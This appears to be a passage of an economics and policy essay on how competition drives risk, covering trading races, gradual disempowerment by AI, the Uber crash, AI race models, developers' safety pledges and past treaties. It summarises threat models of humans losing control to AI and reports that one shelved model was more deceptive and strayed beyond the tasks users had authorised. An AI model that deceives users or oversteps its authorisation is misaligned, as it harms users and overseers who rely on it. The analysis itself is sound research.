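On a stock exchange, some firms post standing offers to buy or sell, which other investors can accept at any moment. Suppose a firm is offering to sell a share for £10.00 when news arrives that makes it worth £10.01. The firm hurries to withdraw its offer, and others hurry to accept it first. The exchange's computer handles messages one at a time in the order they arrive, so one firm wins even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and has the same equipment. Traders call this latency arbitrage. To win more often, firms have paid for microwave links, undersea cables and rooftop space at exchanges.

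These races were hard for researchers to observe because ordinary market records show only the messages that changed the list of offers, which excludes the losers' failed messages. Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading “Arms Race”*, used the London Stock Exchange's own message records, which include failures. Britain's financial regulator used its legal powers to obtain them. According to the 2021 working paper, the data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and about 2.2 billion messages. The economists counted a race when two or more participants tried, at almost the same time, to accept or withdraw offers in the same share at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

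A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the loser's message had reached the exchange first, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races accounted for about a fifth of all trading in these shares, and six firms won 82% of the races.

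An average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading, the races cost investors roughly 0.0042%, or 42p on a trade of £10,000. Aquilina and colleagues say ordinary households need not worry about this when planning for retirement, but the cost adds up for large investors. Firms that post offers expect to lose some races, so they charge everyone a little more. Without the races, the cost of trading immediately would fall by an estimated 17%. In total, the races were worth about £60 million a year in Britain and, by extrapolation, $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

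The worldwide figure rests on the assumption that other exchanges resemble London, and it leaves out currencies, bonds and futures. It also measures the profits that firms compete for, much of which passes from one investor to another. The waste is what firms spend competing for those profits, and in the long run they are unlikely to spend more than they collect. As with the risk of death on the road, one user's gain is partly someone else's loss, so the sum of users' gains overstates the technology's value to society as a whole.

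If one of the six firms stopped buying faster equipment, the others would win its races and investors would pay about as much as before. Banning computers from exchanges would be a poor remedy, because electronic trading has clearly made trading cheaper overall.

### Changing the rules of the exchange

Aquilina and colleagues favour "frequent batch auctions", which Budish had proposed earlier with two other economists. In such an auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then processes them together. A lead of ten millionths of a second would then help only if the interval ended within that lead, which would happen about once in 10,000 races. In the other races, firms that wanted the outdated offer would have to outbid one another for it, and the firm that posted it would have time to withdraw it.

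Later models are less favourable to batch auctions. In *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading*, Eibelshäuser and Smetak (2022) found that batch auctions do not necessarily beat continuous trading when some investors know more than others, because the firms posting offers can then charge more and keep the profit. In *Beyond the Frequency Wall*, Haas and colleagues also conclude that batch auctions do not always make trading cheaper. In their model, longer intervals between auctions help at first by giving news time to become public, but beyond a certain length they drive away impatient investors. These objections concern the cost of trading more than the money firms spend on speed.

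Trading firms have their own objections to such auctions. Johannah Ladd of the FIA European Principal Traders Association, an industry group, told Markets Media that investors could not be sure of their price or of trading at once, and that firms posting offers would have to wait before they could protect themselves against losses. She also thought regulators should leave the choice of system to the market. The first two objections identify real drawbacks, though a tenth of a second is a short wait for anyone not competing on speed. The third is weaker because the firms that win on speed have good reason to prefer the present rules.

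An exchange can instead add a "speed bump", a deliberate delay in handling messages. Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023), in *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, distinguish symmetric bumps from asymmetric ones, which may slow only the orders that accept an existing offer. An asymmetric bump gives the firm that posted the offer time to withdraw it. A bump that delays every message equally leaves their order unchanged, so by itself it would do little about a race between firms reacting to the same news.

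### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control of its own institutions without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep these systems on course partly on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because the systems need human labour and thought.
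3. If AI takes over that work, people will lose some of both kinds of influence.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful results, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to others, for instance when companies use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. If the systems drift far enough together, people may become unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently, and might even be unable to feed themselves.

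The reasons for replacing people with AI connect this case to the ten-user model. A company that has staff check every decision will be slower than a rival that does not. AI can work without rest, and a company can run as many copies as its computers allow. Employers pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human workers but not for software. People also have less reason to train for an occupation they expect AI to take over, which makes the replacement more likely. Governments have reasons to replace people too, because they face military competition and tight budgets, and software does not take bribes or refuse orders.

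Each employer therefore gains b by replacing staff, while everyone shares the slight loss of human bargaining power. An employer that held back would lose customers and barely slow the trend. If the argument is right, this case is worse than heavy cars in two ways. First, the harm may grow faster than the number of adopters. A dictator who replaces half the army with machines still needs the remaining soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, but nobody can refuse once all the soldiers have been replaced. Second, the loss may be irreversible, whereas a country that regrets its heavy cars can buy lighter ones.

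Kulveit and colleagues' best historical evidence is the "rentier state", a government funded by income such as oil revenue instead of its citizens' taxes. Such governments tend to depend less on their people and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison supports the third step but does not show that a democracy would stop being one once its money came from elsewhere. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, but it still relies on its citizens' work and taxes, so it is not a full test either.

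One objection is that the three systems would restrain one another. If people lost their wages to AI, voters could have the state tax the profits and share them out. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem to the state. Citizens who live on public payments have less leverage over a government that no longer needs their taxes, and the government gains leverage over them. Redistribution could fail in this way, but not necessarily, because a government that starts out answerable to voters could set up payments that are hard for a later one to withdraw.

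Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues more broadly that *Gradual Disempowerment*, like a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and describes a society that slides towards disaster "without meaningful opposition". In his view, people organise, resist and change course in response to what they believe a technology will do, sometimes well before it arrives, so society's path is likely to branch or reverse.

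This is a fair complaint about emphasis, but Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They think companies would lobby against restrictions and states could use AI to predict and suppress unrest. They give reasons why resistance might fail but do not estimate how strong it would be. Jedlička does not estimate it either, and he uses historical analogies mainly as illustrations. His alternative is not especially comforting, because he expects the largest disruptions may come from social conflict over AI, including conflict that begins because people anticipate it.

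Other papers have refined the argument. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions might come to treat human judgement as an expensive bottleneck. In this scenario, officials hand more decisions to AI, people get out of practice, and eventually they can no longer challenge the results, although they can still vote. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which looks at how people use AI assistants now, suggests that workers will compete first with teams of people and AI, and only later with AI working alone. If such teams outperform unaided people but their work reflects human values less well, part of the drift could occur while people still hold the jobs. The paper also cautions that deferring to an AI is not necessarily a problem, just as following a doctor's advice is not.

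There is little evidence that any of this has begun. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) examined 177,436 publicly available tools that let AI agents search the web, edit files, send money and perform other tasks. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools for taking action, rather than reading or analysing, rose from 27% to 65% of use. Most of the tools were for software development, and most of those that take action supported work of medium importance, such as editing files.

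Stein writes that the structural risks of AI agents "are mostly theoretical and have not yet materialised". One of his examples is a bank run in which many people's agents withdraw money at once. Each agent would be serving its owner correctly, but the bank would still fail. His remark comes from a review of the risks, not from his own data, which cover tools and downloads and could not have revealed a loss of human influence. It also describes early 2026, when agents were spreading quickly. It is still a useful check on the argument, because he was looking for such harms and had no clear case to report.

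### What to measure

AI also benefits people who do not pay for it. Bengio and colleagues note that people already use general-purpose AI in healthcare, scientific research and education, and a medical discovery can help patients who have never used the software. In the ten-user model, suppose that each adoption also creates a benefit of 8, shared equally by all ten people. If everyone adopts, each person receives a private gain of 3 and a shared benefit of 8, bears a harm of 10, and ends at +1 instead of −7. The right tax falls from 9 to 1.8. A regulator who counted only the harm would set the tax five times too high and stop people from adopting a technology that would leave each of them better off.

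To decide about a technology, a government therefore needs to know how much of the users' gain is new and how much they take from others. It also needs to know how much the technology harms and benefits everyone else, and whether the harm per user grows as more people adopt it. Finally, it needs to know what a remedy would cost and whether people could undo the damage later. Researchers have decent estimates of the harm from heavy cars and of the sums at stake in trading races, although they still disagree about the effects of batch auctions. Nobody has a figure for the harm from gradual disempowerment.

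Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking labour's share of American national income, which has stayed near 60% for over a century, so a lasting fall would be easy to see. They would also track AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major company decisions that AI mainly makes, how much money it spends unsupervised, and how much popular culture people still create. Most of these measure how far people have delegated, which corresponds to the number of adopters in the model. They are weaker measures of harm, because a company might let AI choose all its suppliers and serve its customers better than before.

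Direct measures of influence would be more informative. Researchers could check whether government policy still changes when voters change their minds, or how often appeals against automated decisions succeed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that permanent disempowerment requires both losing influence and having no realistic way to restore it. A country could score badly on these measures for a few years and then recover, so researchers would also have to find out whether people could still take the work back from automated systems.

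Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those that wait may leave society exposed. With cars or share trading, waiting allows more harm each year, but a tax or a new trading rule will work as well later as now. If a loss of influence could become permanent, conclusive figures might arrive too late to use. A government could prepare by keeping some trained officials who can take over from its software. It would be paying for people it seldom needed, but it could still return the work to them if the measurements turned out badly.

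## How competition leads developers to accept more risk

Incentives can make a technology more dangerous while people are still building it. A developer that spends a year testing its product may lose customers or investors to a rival that spends a month. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example was a crash on the night of 18 March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

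### What the car detected

Zwetsloot and Dafoe traced the crash partly to engineers who had switched off emergency braking so that the car would not look bad beside its competitors. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finished its inquiry nine months after their article appeared. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), confirms parts of their account but gives different reasons for the lack of emergency braking.

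The car's own data show what happened in the last six seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", meaning an unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that it would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round it |
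| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement across the road. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to expect them. The car therefore detected an object in good time but identified the danger very late, and it hit her at 39 miles an hour.

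The car had two systems that could have braked. In an emergency, Uber's software waited one second to rule out a false alarm or let the operator take over. After that, it braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision completely, and did not try to soften an impact it could not avoid. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms.

The other system was Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake, which Uber disabled whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

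So Zwetsloot and Dafoe were right that engineers had deliberately disabled a brake that could well have saved her. But the NTSB's report does not mention a fear of looking bad compared with competitors.

### Accident, negligence and incentive

The claim about competitors matches a Business Insider investigation based on internal documents and interviews with seven current and former Uber employees. Uber's self-driving unit was well behind its rivals, and its managers feared that a new chief executive would close it. In November 2017, a member of the product team asked engineers to allow only one "bad experience" per ride in a planned demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced that they were turning off hard braking and sharp swerves.

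They cited safety in their email, arguing that a sudden stop could endanger other drivers and that the operator should already have taken over if the threat was real. One employee pointed out that gentler reactions might also give a smoother ride. The timing suggests that the demonstration may have influenced the decision, but it does not show that the engineers cared more about the demonstration than about false alarms.

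The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for another decision, Uber's move in the autumn of 2017 from two people in each test car to one. Previously, one person had watched the road while the other recorded how the system behaved. Uber told the NTSB that giving both jobs to one person allowed it to run more test vehicles. According to Business Insider's *Uber removed the second backup driver from its self-driving cars*, the change let two drivers log twice as many miles. The NTSB concluded that it had removed a layer of protection and given the remaining operator more to do.

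On the night of the crash, the only operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent about a third of her driving time looking down, and looked up one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Among the contributing factors it listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Green objects in *Death By Uber 4* that this puts most of the blame on a person who was bound to lose concentration after 72 uneventful trips round the same route. The NTSB's own evidence supports him. People are very poor at watching an automated system for failures, according to the NTSB. Uber had also caught 18 operators breaking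 its ban on phones in less than a year, although it seldom checked its in-car videos. Another operator might easily have been looking away too.

Uber's self-driving unit employed more than a thousand people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. Its head of operations also served as safety manager, despite having no experience in safety. Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Zwetsloot and Dafoe similarly complain that analysts look only at the last step. Bruce Landsberg, the vice chairman, wrote that the crash was "not an accident" because it was predictable. Krueger later made the same objection to calling AI disasters accidents.

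All three explanations apply to part of the crash. The software's failure to recognise a pedestrian was the kind of accident engineers expect in an unfinished system. Sending operators out alone with little supervision, after catching so many using their phones, was negligent and arguably reckless. Incentives help explain why Uber wanted more miles from fewer people. They don't explain everything, because Waymo and General Motors faced the same competition and neither had killed a pedestrian, though one death is too few to compare safety records.

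When Uber resumed testing nine months later, it had moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's brake could stay on. It had also put the second person back in the car and dropped the one-second delay, and it reported no increase in false alarms at its new top speed of 25 miles an hour. Uber solved the radar problem within nine months, so before the crash it probably lacked time and motivation more than technical ability.

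### A race between teams

Uber's managers can only be studied through what they wrote and what their employees remember. A mathematical model can isolate the effect of competition by assuming that every developer is equally rational and well-informed about the danger. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI, using these variables:

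- **n** is the number of teams.
- **c** is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and μ. The larger μ is, the more the result depends on skill and the less on taking risks.
- **s** is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions).
- **e** is the enmity between teams. At 0 a team does not care who wins. At 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

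The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of safety precautions, so each precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same s. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning gives it s and losing gives it s(1 − e), so the difference is worth se. On the other hand, it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

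s = μ/(en).

If this is more than 1, the teams take full precautions. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, each chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. Each team's expected result is 0.08, because it has a one-in-five chance of winning and, if it wins, a 40% chance that its AI works. If all five took full precautions, each could expect 0.2. They face a collective action problem, because a team that took full precautions alone would win much less often.

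Armstrong and colleagues then let the teams learn more. The following chances of disaster come from their formulas, with μ = 2 throughout:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

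Greater enmity between teams increases the danger whenever there is any risk. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities does too, which surprised the three researchers. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity (e) is 1, it chooses a safety level (s) of 0.3, because at any higher level the second team could profitably cut its own precautions and overtake it. The chance of disaster is then 70%.

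Two of these patterns can reverse. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability, and falls to 67% if the teams also know each other's. Adding teams can also make the race slightly safer when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and the best of five teams is unlikely to be weak.

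In the case with a 60% risk, the counterfactual test shows that one team's caution would barely reduce the danger. If one of the five teams takes full precautions while the other four carry on as before, that team's chance of winning drops from 20% to about 3%, and the chance of disaster falls only to 58%.

### What the model leaves out

The percentages depend on simplifying assumptions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that there is one prize, that the race ends when a team wins it, that precautions always slow a team down, and that no customer, court or regulator rewards a careful team. These assumptions probably exaggerate the danger for most products. AI companies sell competing models at the same time, and the company with the second-best model can still earn a great deal, which corresponds to a low e.

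Other assumptions make the model too optimistic. It assumes that full precautions remove all the risk, that every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and that the winner loses everything in a disaster, which gives even a hostile team some reason to be careful. Uber had less reason, because the person most at risk from its tests was a pedestrian. In this respect, Uber was more like the ten users who share a harm, each of whom bears only a small part of the harm they cause.

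In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research was close to the case in which no team knows its own capability or its rivals', because nobody knew how hard the problem was. AI companies now publish test scores with each new model and can try out one another's products, so they are nearer to the most dangerous column of the table. They still keep secrets about unreleased models.

### When safer technology does not lower the risk

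*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models states that can deploy a risky technology early or first learn how to make it safer. In the model, if competitors are not yet using the riskiest technologies, research that makes those technologies safer may reduce the danger of a race less than expected, or even increase it. This is because people respond to better protection by taking more risks, which is known as risk compensation.

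For example, suppose a government can deploy an old system with a 1% risk of a disaster that would cause it a loss of 100 units, or a new one with a 12% risk. It values the new system's extra power at 8 units. The additional risk adds an expected loss of 11, so it keeps the old system. Researchers then halve the new system's risk to 6%. The additional risk now adds an expected loss of only 5, so the government switches, and the chance of disaster rises from 1% to 6%. The government is better off by 3, but neighbours who would also suffer the disaster get only the extra risk.

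If the government had valued the extra power at 15, it would have been using the new system from the start, and the same research would have halved the risk. Safety research therefore helps most reliably once developers are already using the riskier technology. Before that, it has to make the technology much safer to make up for the wider use that follows. In the example, the new system would have to become safer than the old one.

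The same work reaches a different conclusion about close races than Armstrong and colleagues did. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a narrow lead makes the winner careless when capabilities are public. Stafford and colleagues found that the danger can come from a competitor that is behind. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing competitor is not very capable, the trailing competitor holds back unless it catches up. If the rivals are very hostile and the trailing competitor is close enough to have a chance, it cuts corners, and the shared risk falls if it draws level. A competitor that has drawn level can wait for a safer version, whereas teams in the older model choose once and cannot wait.

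This model was about states, but Uber looks rather like the dangerous kind of laggard. Its self-driving unit was far behind but still had money and engineers, and its managers expected to lose their jobs if they failed to show progress.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

AI companies have discussed such races openly, and Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy because of them. The policy, first published in September 2023, is a voluntary set of rules for dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

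Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this promise. Anthropic (2026) said the revision was meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for safety work, risk reports with provisions for outside review, and an appendix on commitments that relate to competitors.

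The company's main reason was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also said governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety.

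The race model supports the weaker claim in this reasoning, that a company that pauses alone will hardly reduce the risk. It gives less support to the stronger claim, that pausing would increase the risk. In the case with a 60% risk, if one of the five teams leaves and the other four know it, they compete less fiercely and the risk falls to 50%. Anthropic's conclusion requires that its rivals would not slow down and that it is more careful than they are. The first assumption is plausible, since rivals could take over its customers. The second may also be true, but any company in a race can believe this about itself, and none will pause if they all do.

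In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers also cite the February 2026 decision. The signatories include Judea Pearl, Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, as well as some people who want AI to develop faster.

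One defence is that the promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Earlier versions warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This answers the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means that the promise to pause was weakest when rivals were pressing ahead, which is when it would matter most.

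### OpenAI's shelved model

Seven months later OpenAI did hold back. It had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

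OpenAI withheld the model even though it had capable rivals and no law required it to do so. This shows that a leading developer can still choose caution under competition. In the race models, a company with some lead or some loyal customers can withstand a delay.

However, OpenAI gave up much less than Anthropic had once promised to. It cancelled one release but kept developing models, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic's original policy called for it to stop development as well until the safeguards were in place, unless it revised the policy because other developers had made no similar commitment. A company can usually estimate the cost of a few weeks' delay, but not the cost of an open-ended pause.

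OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers do not want software that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder test of whether a developer will hold a model back would be one that its users like but that endangers other people.

### Whether safety pays

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case that such races are an ordinary problem. They accept that companies often compete by neglecting safety, citing steamboats, mining and meatpacking as examples. In their view, these races ended once regulation made companies pay for the harm they caused. Regulators can do this through standards and inspections, liability, or labels that help buyers recognise safe products.

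Self-driving cars are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's main examples. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise, which General Motors owned, expanded more aggressively, lost its California permit after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business. Uber sold its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor think poor safety was part of the reason Cruise and Uber failed in this market.

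Events after Herzberg's death support them. Uber stopped all its road tests the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission to test a week later. By the end of the year, Uber had created an independent safety department and hired experienced people to run it. A single crash, with the publicity and official pressure that followed, had made safety much more valuable to the company.

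The comparison between companies is weaker evidence. Business Insider's sources described Uber as far behind its rivals, and its managers already feared closure before the crash. Failure in the market may therefore have led to carelessness, as the model of the desperate laggard would predict, as well as resulting from it. There are too few companies to separate the two effects.

Regulation was also slow and patchy. At the time of the NTSB's report, federal officials invited developers to submit safety assessments but did not require them or evaluate the ones they received. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California alone. Arizona had no application process through which officials could have noticed that Uber lacked a safety plan. The NTSB recommended making the assessments mandatory.

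Reporting rules can encourage developers to take more risk, even when they comply. California requires developers of self-driving cars to report how often their systems hand control back to a person. The NTSB notes the criticism that a developer can improve this figure by letting the system carry on for longer in doubtful situations, which makes the tests more dangerous. Uber had created a similar incentive by measuring its progress in miles driven without human help. According to Business Insider, the company later admitted that some of its measures had produced "perverse incentives".

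Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that cars are a favourable case, because when a car hits someone, investigators can usually establish whose car it was and what went wrong. Harm from social media is much harder to trace to one company's product, and they think both markets and regulators have handled it badly. They also leave military AI out of their argument, although the competitors there are states, with no authority above them to set the rules.

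The remaining disagreement is about whether people will be able to learn from AI's failures. Steamboat inspectors and road safety officials learned from accidents that killed some people but left others able to change the rules. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread gradually, over decades, which would give regulators many such lessons. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the first serious failure would leave no chance to correct it. If developers' mistakes stay small and traceable, liability and inspection can probably make caution profitable, as they have elsewhere. But if the first large mistake could be irreversible, governments would have to impose costs on risky development before any accident, with much less evidence about which precautions work.

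## Agreements and rules that change the incentives

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team that takes full precautions alone will probably lose the race and hardly reduce the risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe concluded that coordinating a change in everyone's behaviour is often the most effective remedy for such risks, and sometimes the only one.

An agreement needs a shared definition of the problem, an agreed limit, a way to monitor compliance and a way to punish violations. Monitoring and punishment can partly substitute for each other. Suppose a company would earn $10 billion by breaking the limit. If inspectors catch one violator in five, the fine has to exceed $50 billion to deter the company. If they catch four in five, a fine of just over $12.5 billion is enough.

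Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed to two agreements that held off the unwanted effects of a new technology, at least for a while: the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union.

### The Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers put chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the chemicals were cheap, did not burn and were not poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the gases would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. The chlorine would destroy ozone, which shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring.

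No single can of hairspray did measurable damage to the ozone layer, and a manufacturer that was alone in giving up CFCs would have lost sales to others. In September 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the 1990s. As evidence of the damage grew, governments tightened the schedule, and in 1992 industrial countries agreed to stop almost completely by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

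Substitutes made this affordable. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could have alternatives ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. They would cost more than CFCs, and without regulation customers had no reason to pay extra, so companies had little reason to develop them. Hydrofluorocarbons, one group of substitutes, do not deplete the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so in 2016 governments amended the protocol to reduce those too.

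The protocol also banned members from trading CFCs, and later products containing them, with countries that had not joined. This made staying out less attractive as membership grew. Suppose a country would lose 4 units of income by joining, but would lose 1 unit by staying out for each member that refused to trade with it. It would lose less by staying out if there were three members, but less by joining if there were five, and each new member would increase the loss from staying out. The first members had to be numerous and large enough to start this process, and the protocol did not take effect until at least 11 countries, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

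Poorer countries objected that they had done little of the damage and could not afford the new equipment. In 1990 the industrial countries set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since spent more than $4 billion, and every member of the United Nations has ratified the protocol.

Countries have cut their use of the controlled chemicals by about 99%. According to a 2022 scientific assessment for the United Nations, the ozone layer is expected to return to its 1980 thickness by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica.

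Checks on compliance relied on national reports of production and trade, but scientists could also sample the air. In 2018 a team led by American government scientists reported that emissions of one gas, CFC-11, had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Scientists used measurements from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions had fallen back by 2019.

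However, this problem was easier than most. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the protocol would bring the United States long-run benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, the benefit would still have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States, the largest consumer, therefore had good reason to act whatever others did, unlike a company in a close race or a government that fears a surprise attack.

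### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In the 1960s both superpowers were developing interceptors to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. A weapon that only destroys other weapons looks harmless. In 1967, when US defence secretary Robert McNamara urged Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin to limit interceptors, Kosygin answered that defence was moral and attack was not.

McNamara worried about how a defence would combine with a first strike. Suppose that each side has 1,000 warheads and a defence that can stop 100. The defence is nearly useless against a full attack, since 900 warheads get through. But if one side strikes first and destroys 900 of the other's warheads on the ground, its defence can stop the remaining 100. The defence would then protect the attacker from retaliation, and so weaken the other side's second-strike capability. Each government would also have reason to build more missiles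 to overwhelm the other's interceptors, which would cost both money without making either safer.

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972. It banned missile defence of a whole country and allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. A 1974 protocol reduced the limit to one site per side. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States defended a missile field in North Dakota but closed the site in 1976, within months of finishing it. The treaty also banned interceptors at sea, in the air, in space and on mobile launchers, partly because a mobile system could spread across a country too quickly for the other side to respond.

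The United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other's compliance with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty by satellite, without on-site inspections. Each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide what they were meant to detect, and a joint commission discussed complaints. Satellite monitoring worked because a national missile defence needs enormous radars that take years to build. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, although the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. The Soviet government denied the violation for years, then admitted it in 1989 and agreed to take the radar down. The main penalty for cheating was that the other side could build a defence too, and that threat was credible because there were only two parties.

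The arms race continued after the treaty. A companion agreement froze the number of missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile and added thousands during the 1970s.

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty. He argued that it kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states that had a few missiles and had not signed the treaty. The withdrawal took effect in June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

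No rapid build-up followed. The two countries had agreed in May 2002 to cut their deployed warheads, and they agreed to cut them again in 2010. The United States installed only 44 long-range interceptors, in Alaska and California, which could not stop a large Russian attack. But in 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons designed to evade missile defences, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. Soviet engineers had begun work on one of them, a gliding warhead, in the 1980s while the treaty was in force, so the withdrawal is at best a partial explanation.

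### How AI compares

| Condition | Montreal Protocol | ABM Treaty | The most capable AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definition of the problem | Yes, once scientists had found the damage | Yes, after several years of argument | In part: leading companies warn of losing control of AI, but governments also see a contest |
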